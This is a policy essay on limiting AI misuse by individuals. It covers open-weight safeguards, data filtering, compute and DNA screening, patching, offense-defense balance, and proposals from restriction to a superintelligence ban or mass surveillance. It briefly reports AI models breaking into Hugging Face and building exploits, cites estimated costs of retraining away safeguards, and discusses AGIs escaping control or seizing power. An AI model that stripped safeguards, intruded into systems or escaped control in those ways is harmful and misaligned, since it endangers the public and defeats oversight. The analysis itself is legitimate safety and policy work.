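A developer has the most control over a model before publishing its weights. Testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests reveals little, because anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals. The developer can learn more by retraining the model for harm in a secure setting and measuring what it can do. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release.

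Such a test has to come before release. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, because people were downloading their own copies more than three million times a month.

In a staged release, the developer gives a few people access before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model for two weeks before Z.ai released the weights. The delay gives the partners time to fix some flaws, but it adds only two weeks to a lag of about six months.

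Developers could also keep part of a model on their own servers while people run most of it themselves, or encrypt the model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues describe both as unsolved. Nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part, and current encryption methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while the smaller "Flash" version of GLM-5.3 has 320 billion.

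A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on text from which they had removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. One filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list. Another sent such documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

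The filtered models did as well as an ordinary model on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on biological text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. An extra safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

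Ten thousand steps cost little to compute. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing that safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who had suitable data and knew how to retrain a model. In their own experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins, removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral tasks and left other abilities almost unchanged. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, between $47 and $79 of computing restored its ability to model viral proteins.

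The protection was also uneven. Most of the loss in ability was on one family of viruses, with hardly any on some others. But filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and reversing it in them took more resources.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing a subject while the model learned everything else. They used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

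If the cost of undoing a filter rises in proportion to model size, undoing one on a model 100 times larger than the protein model would cost about $5,000–8,000. If suppression multiplied that cost by 20, it would be roughly $100,000–160,000. This estimate is rough because it combines results from very different models, but it suggests that such safeguards could make tampering too expensive for most individuals.

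Most individuals could use a copy that somebody else had altered, so the safeguard must deter even the richest person willing to post one. That person may also have made other changes to the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that altered weights can contain lasting backdoors, so a hobbyist who downloads an unrestricted model may unknowingly help a criminal.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best when a developer removes an entire scientific field. Hacking knowledge is harder to remove because a model that can't recognise a security flaw can't help anyone repair it. A related method would store dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer could cut out before publishing. Trusted users could still have the complete version, as they do with closed models.

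The leading open models have much weaker protection than these experiments suggest is possible. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. AISI's testers met little resistance from the models they examined.

### Limits on computing power

Governments could try to control the hardware instead. Cloud companies rent out the chips that AI needs, and a law could require them to check who their customers are and report very large orders. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers.

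This would work much better for training than for use. Epoch AI estimates that training GLM-4.7, an earlier Z.ai model, took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. At the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume for an advanced chip, this is about 3.8 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips running for a month. A cloud company would notice an order that large. Restoring the filtered protein model took only 12 to 20 hours on one chip, which would look like an ordinary student project. Running a finished model can take even less computing, and someone with a gaming card at home can do it without a cloud company.

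Even a limit on training weakens over time. If costs keep halving every six and a half months, a training run that needs 5,000 chips today will need about 500 of the chips available in 22 months. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect oversight of the largest developers to address the worst risks only "for a time". A training limit can still indirectly protect the public from misuse by individuals, by delaying the companies whose models those individuals would otherwise download.

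Limits on use might restrict how much one person can do at once, since running thousands of agents takes more hardware than running one. But at the prices in AISI's test, a thousand long attack attempts would cost about $1,200 to $46,000, which would stop some individuals but few organised criminals.

Export rules have a similar gap. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. The exemption is sensible because export controls cannot retrieve files that people worldwide have already copied. In the United States, the White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly do not cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier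 on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Screening DNA orders

A chokepoint is a step outside the AI system that an attacker must pass and that other people can guard. Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs DNA, and most people would have to order it from a company. The company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

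In practice, many companies have screened orders badly. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in 2024 that 36 of the 38 providers they tested had filled orders for simply disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. The pieces alone could not infect anyone, and turning them into a virus would take considerable skill, but a capable AI system might help to supply that skill.

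AI can also make the orders harder to recognise. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software still missed about 3% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

An attacker needs only one careless company. Suppose each of 38 companies independently has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous order. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9³⁸, or about 2%, so a buyer who tries them all has about a 98% chance of success. If every refusal were reported and the police acted before the buyer could try again, the buyer would get only one attempt, with a 10% chance of success. Sharing reports therefore matters as much as improving the software, although it would not stop a buyer who knew which companies were careless.

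American rules have relied on conditions attached to federal funding. A 2024 framework directed federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen, and an executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. Someone spending their own money could still look for a company that doesn't screen. A law requiring every seller to screen would close that gap within one country, but it would also need to cover the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

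### Repairing software faster

Hackers don't need to order any materials, so defence in computer security depends more on fixing flaws. AI has made finding them much faster. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

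However, a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is then in more danger than before. Turning a fix into an attack used to take rare expertise. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 Windows fixes, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code.

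By October an open model could do some of this too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Software makers can reduce this danger by keeping a fix private until the update is ready, then installing the update automatically.

Automatic updates suit a browser better than a factory or a hospital, where an update might stop an important machine from working. Much old equipment also has no maker left to repair it. *a year to fix security*, a software developer's blog post from 2026, argues that the best models can now find and repair flaws quickly enough, and that the hard part left is installing the repairs. It probably understates the difficulty of finding every flaw, but it is right that installation is the longest delay.

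### Catching an epidemic early

If an attacker gets past the chokepoints and starts an epidemic, early detection can save many lives. If infections double every five days, detecting the disease 20 days earlier means finding it four doublings sooner, when there are a sixteenth as many cases. Doctors may not notice a new disease until patients become seriously ill, but laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater before then.

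People would still need protection after an outbreak was detected. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from a published genetic sequence to authorisation. Governments and vaccine makers have since set a goal of 100 days, but an epidemic that doubled every five days could grow about a million-fold in that time if nothing slowed it. Masks, better ventilation and isolation would have to protect people until a vaccine arrived. These measures would also work against diseases that arose naturally or escaped from a laboratory, so they are worth having even if very few people ever try to start an epidemic.

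### Can defence keep up?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments should accept that AI abilities will spread and concentrate on preparing before they do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls the time available an "adaptation buffer", which runs from when people can see an ability coming until it is widely available. She considers trying to stop the spread less realistic and more authoritarian, because as costs fall, governments would have to control ever smaller amounts of computing power and eventually watch what people do on ordinary computers.

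The lags measured in 2026 support Toner's view that there is a buffer, and Firefox shows that a well-organised defender can use one. But a six-month buffer is too short to pass a law, build a wastewater-testing network or replace a hospital's computers, so those preparations have to start before anyone has seen the dangerous ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

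Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much more pessimistic. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly everything a capable person can. Many people hope that if most AGIs are well behaved, they will protect people from the few that are not. Byrnes gives several reasons why they may fail. Destroying something can be much easier than protecting it, people may not trust good systems enough to let them act, and defenders may lack the resources they need. It may also be too late to contain a dangerous system by the time it exists.

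Byrnes concludes that only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, or creating friendly systems that would protect people without accepting human correction. The argument is about systems that have escaped human control, but most of it also applies to a person who gives a powerful system a harmful goal, since in both cases the attacker can ignore the rules that restrain everyone else.

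The trust problem has already arisen on a small scale. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face tried to use AI to investigate. Axios reported that the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so the company used GLM-5.2, a weaker model. Better customer checks might have solved this problem, which suggests that people can overcome some of Byrnes's obstacles without extreme measures.

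otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, compare attack and defence field by field. They had help from AI with about half of the text, and they describe their ratings as speculative, so the table is more useful as a list of things to investigate than as evidence.

| Field | Advantage now | What could help defenders | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
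| Biology | Strongly with attackers | Rapid detection, locally made treatments | Whether detection can outpace the creation of diseases |
| Computer security | Moderately with attackers | Automatic repair, mathematical proof that code is safe | How fast defenders adopt the tools |
| Mass propaganda | Unclear, perhaps with attackers | AI fact-checking | Whether truth tends to win |
| Persuading one person | Depends on the case | AI advisers that detect manipulation | Whether advisers can do this reliably |
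| Physical attacks | Depends on the case | Better surveillance, stronger buildings, defences against drones | New weapons, speed of response |

They recommend several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. If three independent layers each miss one attack in five, only one attack in 125 gets past them all. But layers in one field don't protect another. Otto.barten and Martin call this the "single domain theorem": if winning in one field is enough for attackers to take over, defending the other fields successfully won't stop them. They are writing about AI systems that seize power, but an individual who wants to cause a catastrophe also needs only one field with weak defences.

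Otto.barten and Martin add that defenders have to obey the law. A security company that finds a dangerous flaw in thousands of strangers' computers generally can't legally break in to repair it, while an attacker can break into all of them. However, defenders can hire staff openly, raise money and get help from the police.

Software and biology differ partly in how repairs spread. Finding a software flaw gives defenders most of what they need to fix it, and copying the fix costs almost nothing. Anthropic reports that after Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks, Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After discovering how a virus could harm people, scientists still have to develop a vaccine and test it for safety, factories have to make a dose for each person, and people have to agree to take it. Pilz and colleagues likewise suggest that the leaders' stronger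 models could find software flaws before weaker models exploit them, but that in biotechnology even a superior model may not be enough.

However, defenders have more chances to stop a biological attack than a cyberattack before it happens, because the attacker has to buy materials and work in a laboratory, whereas a hacker needs only a laptop.

Toner's approach is therefore stronger for software, where defenders can use a six-month lead to repair systems before attackers have the same tools. Even there, it works only for those who can install the repairs. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that ransomware criminals can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. In biology, it makes more sense to use the time for screening and detection, and to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of open models for as long as possible. Pilz and colleagues similarly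 advise governments to prepare ways to restrict abilities that heavily favour attackers.

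## Should individuals have access to the strongest systems at all?

If defenders can't always prepare in time, governments could try to keep the strongest AI systems away from private individuals. The main proposals differ over which abilities to hold back, who should still have access to them, and whether anyone should build more powerful systems yet.

### Treating dangerous abilities like uranium

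Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for restricting some abilities and sharing the rest. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a data company, when they wrote. They base the choice on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier. They would let technologies that favour defence spread freely, and restrict those that favour attack if the harm could grow into a catastrophe. If the harm would stay local, they consider the matter debatable.

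Under this rule, individuals would keep most of what AI offers but lose unrestricted help with making pandemic viruses and attacking critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can resist attacks fairly well, but they expect attackers to keep the advantage against power grids and waterworks, which often run on old software.

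Some people want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the owner said they were. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if someone moved it to a forbidden country. An international agreement would ban the release of any open-weight model as capable as an expert virologist. Virologists could still use such a model through a provider that had checked who they were.

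The best argument Hendrycks and colleagues make is that even enemies have reason to cooperate on keeping dangerous technology from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might track its AI chips for the same reason.

The comparison with uranium works better for chips than for models, because anyone can copy a model's files. The ban on virologist models may also come too late. OpenAI's o3 outperformed most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in early 2025, and open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. If the agreement used a similar test, some published models would probably already exceed the limit.

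### Sharing widely and defending better

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, because the harm depends on who receives the email and where its link leads. Email filters and banks have more of this information. They also argue that restricting access to models creates a single point of failure. A country that relies on keeping a capability from attackers is unprepared when one copy of the model leaks.

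Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, calls a similar programme "defensive acceleration". In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies, such as air filtration and secure software, that protect people without anyone having to decide who deserves protection. His reasons are partly political, since he thinks that where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, people can stay free without a powerful ruler to protect them. In early 2025 he also suggested that the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

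Bostrom had earlier proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he noted that this only buys time when protection will always be much harder than destruction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to take decades to absorb AI, because organisations change slowly. This is reassuring about some of AI's effects, but it weakens a plan that depends on hospitals and water companies improving their defences.

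### Publishing the weights

Supporters of open release want people to be able to run strong models without anyone's permission. One reason is research, such as the experiments on removing dangerous knowledge from models, which were possible only because the researchers could retrain the models and inspect the results. Another is competition, since a customer who can run a free model doesn't have to accept a company's prices or rules.

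The argument for letting people run models independently of a provider became stronger in 2026. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic suspended it for all customers for more than two weeks. Nobody could have cut off people running their own copies of a model in this way. Hugging Face also had to fall back on an open-weight model to investigate the break-in it suffered.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered the misuse objection in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their far greater computing power to keep criminals in check. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued more cautiously that year, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, that critics should measure "marginal risk", the risk an open model adds beyond what people can already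 do with search engines and closed models.

That is the right question to ask about a single release, but asking it of each release separately can miss their combined effect. If each new model makes an attacker only 10% more capable than the last one did, ten releases make the attacker 2.6 times as capable. Zuckerberg's argument also depends on the large institutions using their advantage in time. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

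### Not building them yet

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. "Superintelligence" usually means AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules and begun reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

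A ban that worked would protect people from misuse by individuals, firms and governments, because there would be no system to misuse. The sponsors also argue that companies won't stop by themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all promised to pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep that promise. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face break-in, though only for two weeks.

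Some people in the industry agree with the bill's sponsors. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence could affect individuals much sooner than its name suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, explains that the bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. The bill's sponsors say that today's models can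 do both. Read literally, the bill might therefore criminalise a hobbyist for keeping a copy of a strong open-weight model. Reason notes that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The later wording sets a higher bar by requiring a system to exceed human abilities across most domains, but the list of precursors makes this change less important.

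Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because countries can't check whether their rivals have stopped. The bill avoids the first problem within the United States, where stopping would be compulsory. But the United States still couldn't check whether other countries had stopped, and the developers of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

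The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and President Trump had told the United Nations the day before that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it.

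### If only firms and states have them

Restricting individuals leaves powerful optimisers with firms and governments, which may abuse them on a larger scale. Amodei writes that we should worry about people using AI to seize or hold power, "likely substantially more so" than about individuals using it to cause destruction. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with leading AI industries, then about undemocratic countries that host large data centres. He puts AI companies fourth, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one.

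His argument starts from a weakness of every dictatorship: it needs people to carry out its orders. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may warn the person they are supposed to arrest. AI systems could do the same work without refusing orders or warning anyone. The die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues showed a small version of this difference between human and AI agents.

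Amodei describes how a government might use such systems. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and a model could read billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so directly. Personal AI agents could influence their users' beliefs over many years, and another system could plan the whole campaign. Elected leaders could do these things too, because so few people would have to cooperate.

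He doubts that existing protections would be enough. Nuclear weapons might not deter a state whose AI could find its enemies' submarines, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a moment that clearly justified a nuclear response. Other countries could defend themselves only with AI of similar strength, and the leading country might keep extending its lead by using each generation of AI to build the next. Even if several countries stayed equally strong, each could oppress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own.

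That last point seems like a reason to give everyone a powerful system, though Amodei doesn't draw this conclusion. Access would help a journalist search leaked documents or a dissident secure a phone, but it would not make them equal to a government. A person with a subscription can run a few agents, while a government with a data centre might run millions. Zuckerberg's argument for open release depends on institutions having enough extra computing power to control criminals, but if they do, they can control citizens in the same way.

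Individual access is therefore a fairly weak defence against a powerful state. Rival states, independent courts, competing companies and employees who can refuse orders probably do more. Amodei's own remedies mostly try to strengthen such checks. He wants laws against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He also wants oversight of autonomous weapons, possibly by more than the executive branch, so that a handful of people can't command a drone army alone. He suggests that AI companies could publicly promise not to let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. He also wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors as well as the Chinese government.

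Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between states. They expect that if one country tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with spies and hackers and in the extreme case with missiles. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Deterrence might stop one state from ruling the rest, at some risk of starting a war by mistake, but it wouldn't protect citizens from their own government.

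### When restriction lowers the total risk

Suppose a restriction lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by an individual by *x*, but raises the yearly chance that a firm or government seizes power by *y*. If the seizure of power would be *K* times as bad as the catastrophe, the restriction reduces expected harm only when:

*x* > *K* × *y*

One possible restriction would limit an AI system's help with biology to people with relevant doctorates. On Righetti's estimates, this would reduce the annual risk of a deliberate epidemic by at most 0.86 percentage points. If a seizure of power would be ten times as bad as the epidemic, the restriction is worth having only if it raises the annual chance of a seizure by less than about 1 in 1,200.

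Nobody can estimate *y* that precisely, but it is possible to ask how each restriction might increase it.

| Restriction | What individuals lose | What a government or firm could gain |
|---|---|---|
| No help with pandemic viruses | Almost nothing they could use to resist an abusive government | Very little |
| Identity checks for hacking tools | Anonymity, and some independent security work | A list of security researchers |
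| Storing everyone's requests | Privacy | A record of what people ask and believe |
| Chips that need regular permission to run | Control of their own computers | The power to switch off a critic or competitor |
| No strong open-weight models | A way to work without a provider | Control over what people may use AI for |

The first restriction looks like a clear gain, because a free society doesn't need its citizens to be able to start epidemics. Whether the others are worthwhile depends more on who runs them and who can inspect their work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that some chips should need regular authorisation to keep working, which would make stolen chips less useful. But a government that extended this requirement from data centres to home computers could use it to control people.

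Sometimes a restriction only moves the risk. A government employee with full access can still misuse the system, perhaps with more resources than a private person. An attacker rejected by one provider can go to another. And if an open-weight model catches up after six months, *x* falls towards zero while the stored requests and the switches in the chips remain. A restriction is therefore easier to justify if it covers a narrow ability and ends when it no longer protects people.

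A ban on building advanced systems would also give officials power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column hostile to the Sanders–Casar proposal, accepts that the dangers are serious but warns that a Cabinet department deciding which systems may proceed could become politicised. The warning applies equally to restricting access, because both policies give officials control over a valuable technology, and they may favour their friends.

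### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers what options would remain if restriction failed and anybody could cause a catastrophe with materials too common to remove. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that technology will eventually reach a level at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless two things change. States would need the ability to stop practically any individual from committing an act that nearly everyone condemns, and the world would need a reliable way to make states cooperate. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

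He considers gentler solutions first. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a disaster. Changing people's motives would help only a little, because even a tiny apocalyptic residual could be enough to cause a catastrophe. That leaves what he calls preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

To show how far this might go, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, which classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and may ask the wearer to explain or may send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have other sensors. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse.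 Bostrom calculated in 2019 that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Even this system would accuse many innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, a world of eight billion people has 8,000 of them. At Bostrom's ratio, the system could jail no more than 800,000 innocent people, or one in 10,000. If it jailed one in 1,000, that would be eight million.

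One country could also ruin the plan by refusing to take part, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom therefore concludes that the world would need an institution able to compel every state. He notes that a single dominant superpower would be enough for this purpose alone. He adds that it may be too late to build any of this once the danger is obvious. The world has known about the danger of nuclear war for decades and still hasn't removed it.

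The most serious objection, which Bostrom raises himself, is that such a system could create a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A despot could use the tags to find every rebel, an intolerant majority could use them to punish unusual ways of living, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth it. Amodei's argument makes the danger look worse, because AI could replace the people who watch the recordings, and they are one of the few checks on the system. He regards domestic mass surveillance as entirely illegitimate and suggests that some large-scale uses should count as crimes against humanity.

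Robin Hanson replies in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against rewriting a law to deal with one extreme case, and Hanson thinks policy about the future needs the same caution. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an unlikely one that government might cause. He wants people to look as hard for new dangers of stronger governance as Bostrom looks for new benefits. Hanson would rather first improve how governments make decisions, so that any new powers do less harm.

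Hanson's warning is persuasive against the freedom tag, which would immediately give governments a tool of oppression in return for protection against a technology that may never exist. It is less persuasive against smaller early measures that Bostrom also suggests, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers instead of selling DNA-making machines to anyone. These measures would be useful against ordinary accidents and crimes, so the case for them doesn't depend on an extreme scenario.

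### The facts in dispute

The four positions share many values but make different assumptions about the world.

| Question | Restriction | Wide access with defences | Open release | Not building yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people would do great harm? | Enough to matter, even if very few | Few enough for defences to stop | Few, and most already have similar tools | Less important, since a system could escape control without them |
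| How fast do abilities spread? | Slowly enough for controls to help | Too fast to rely on controls | So fast that one more release adds little | Slowly, if the leading developers stop |
| Does defence keep pace? | Not in biology or old infrastructure | Yes, if people invest in it | Yes, especially if defenders have open tools | Not against superintelligence |
| Whom must people trust? | Governments and providers to choose users fairly | Governments and firms to build defences | Mostly other users | A regulator, and eventually foreign governments |

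The number of dangerous people matters most when each can do only limited damage. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there are about 8,000 such people in the world, and civilisation might not survive them. It would probably survive if the figure were one in a billion, which is eight people. But if a single attack could kill billions, eight attackers are as alarming as 8,000, so better estimates of how many people would attack would do little to settle the argument over access.

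Restricting access to the strongest systems is useful only until equally capable systems become widely available. That lag is now about six months. Restriction would be much more attractive if the lag were five years, and nearly pointless if it were a few weeks. A ban on building stronger systems could lengthen the lag only if foreign developers also stopped or depended on American advances.

Defence may keep pace with some abilities and not others, so someone could consistently support wide access to tools for finding software flaws and tight restrictions on help with biological viruses. Hendrycks and colleagues' rule implies something close to this, although they are more pessimistic than Narayanan and Kapoor about how much software defenders can repair in time.

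Trust is the hardest of these to measure, because an institution that behaves well today may have different leaders in ten years. People tend to prefer restriction if they trust governments more than strangers, and open release if they fear governments more. Evidence can narrow this disagreement if the institutions let outsiders see whom they refuse, what they record and how often they make mistakes.
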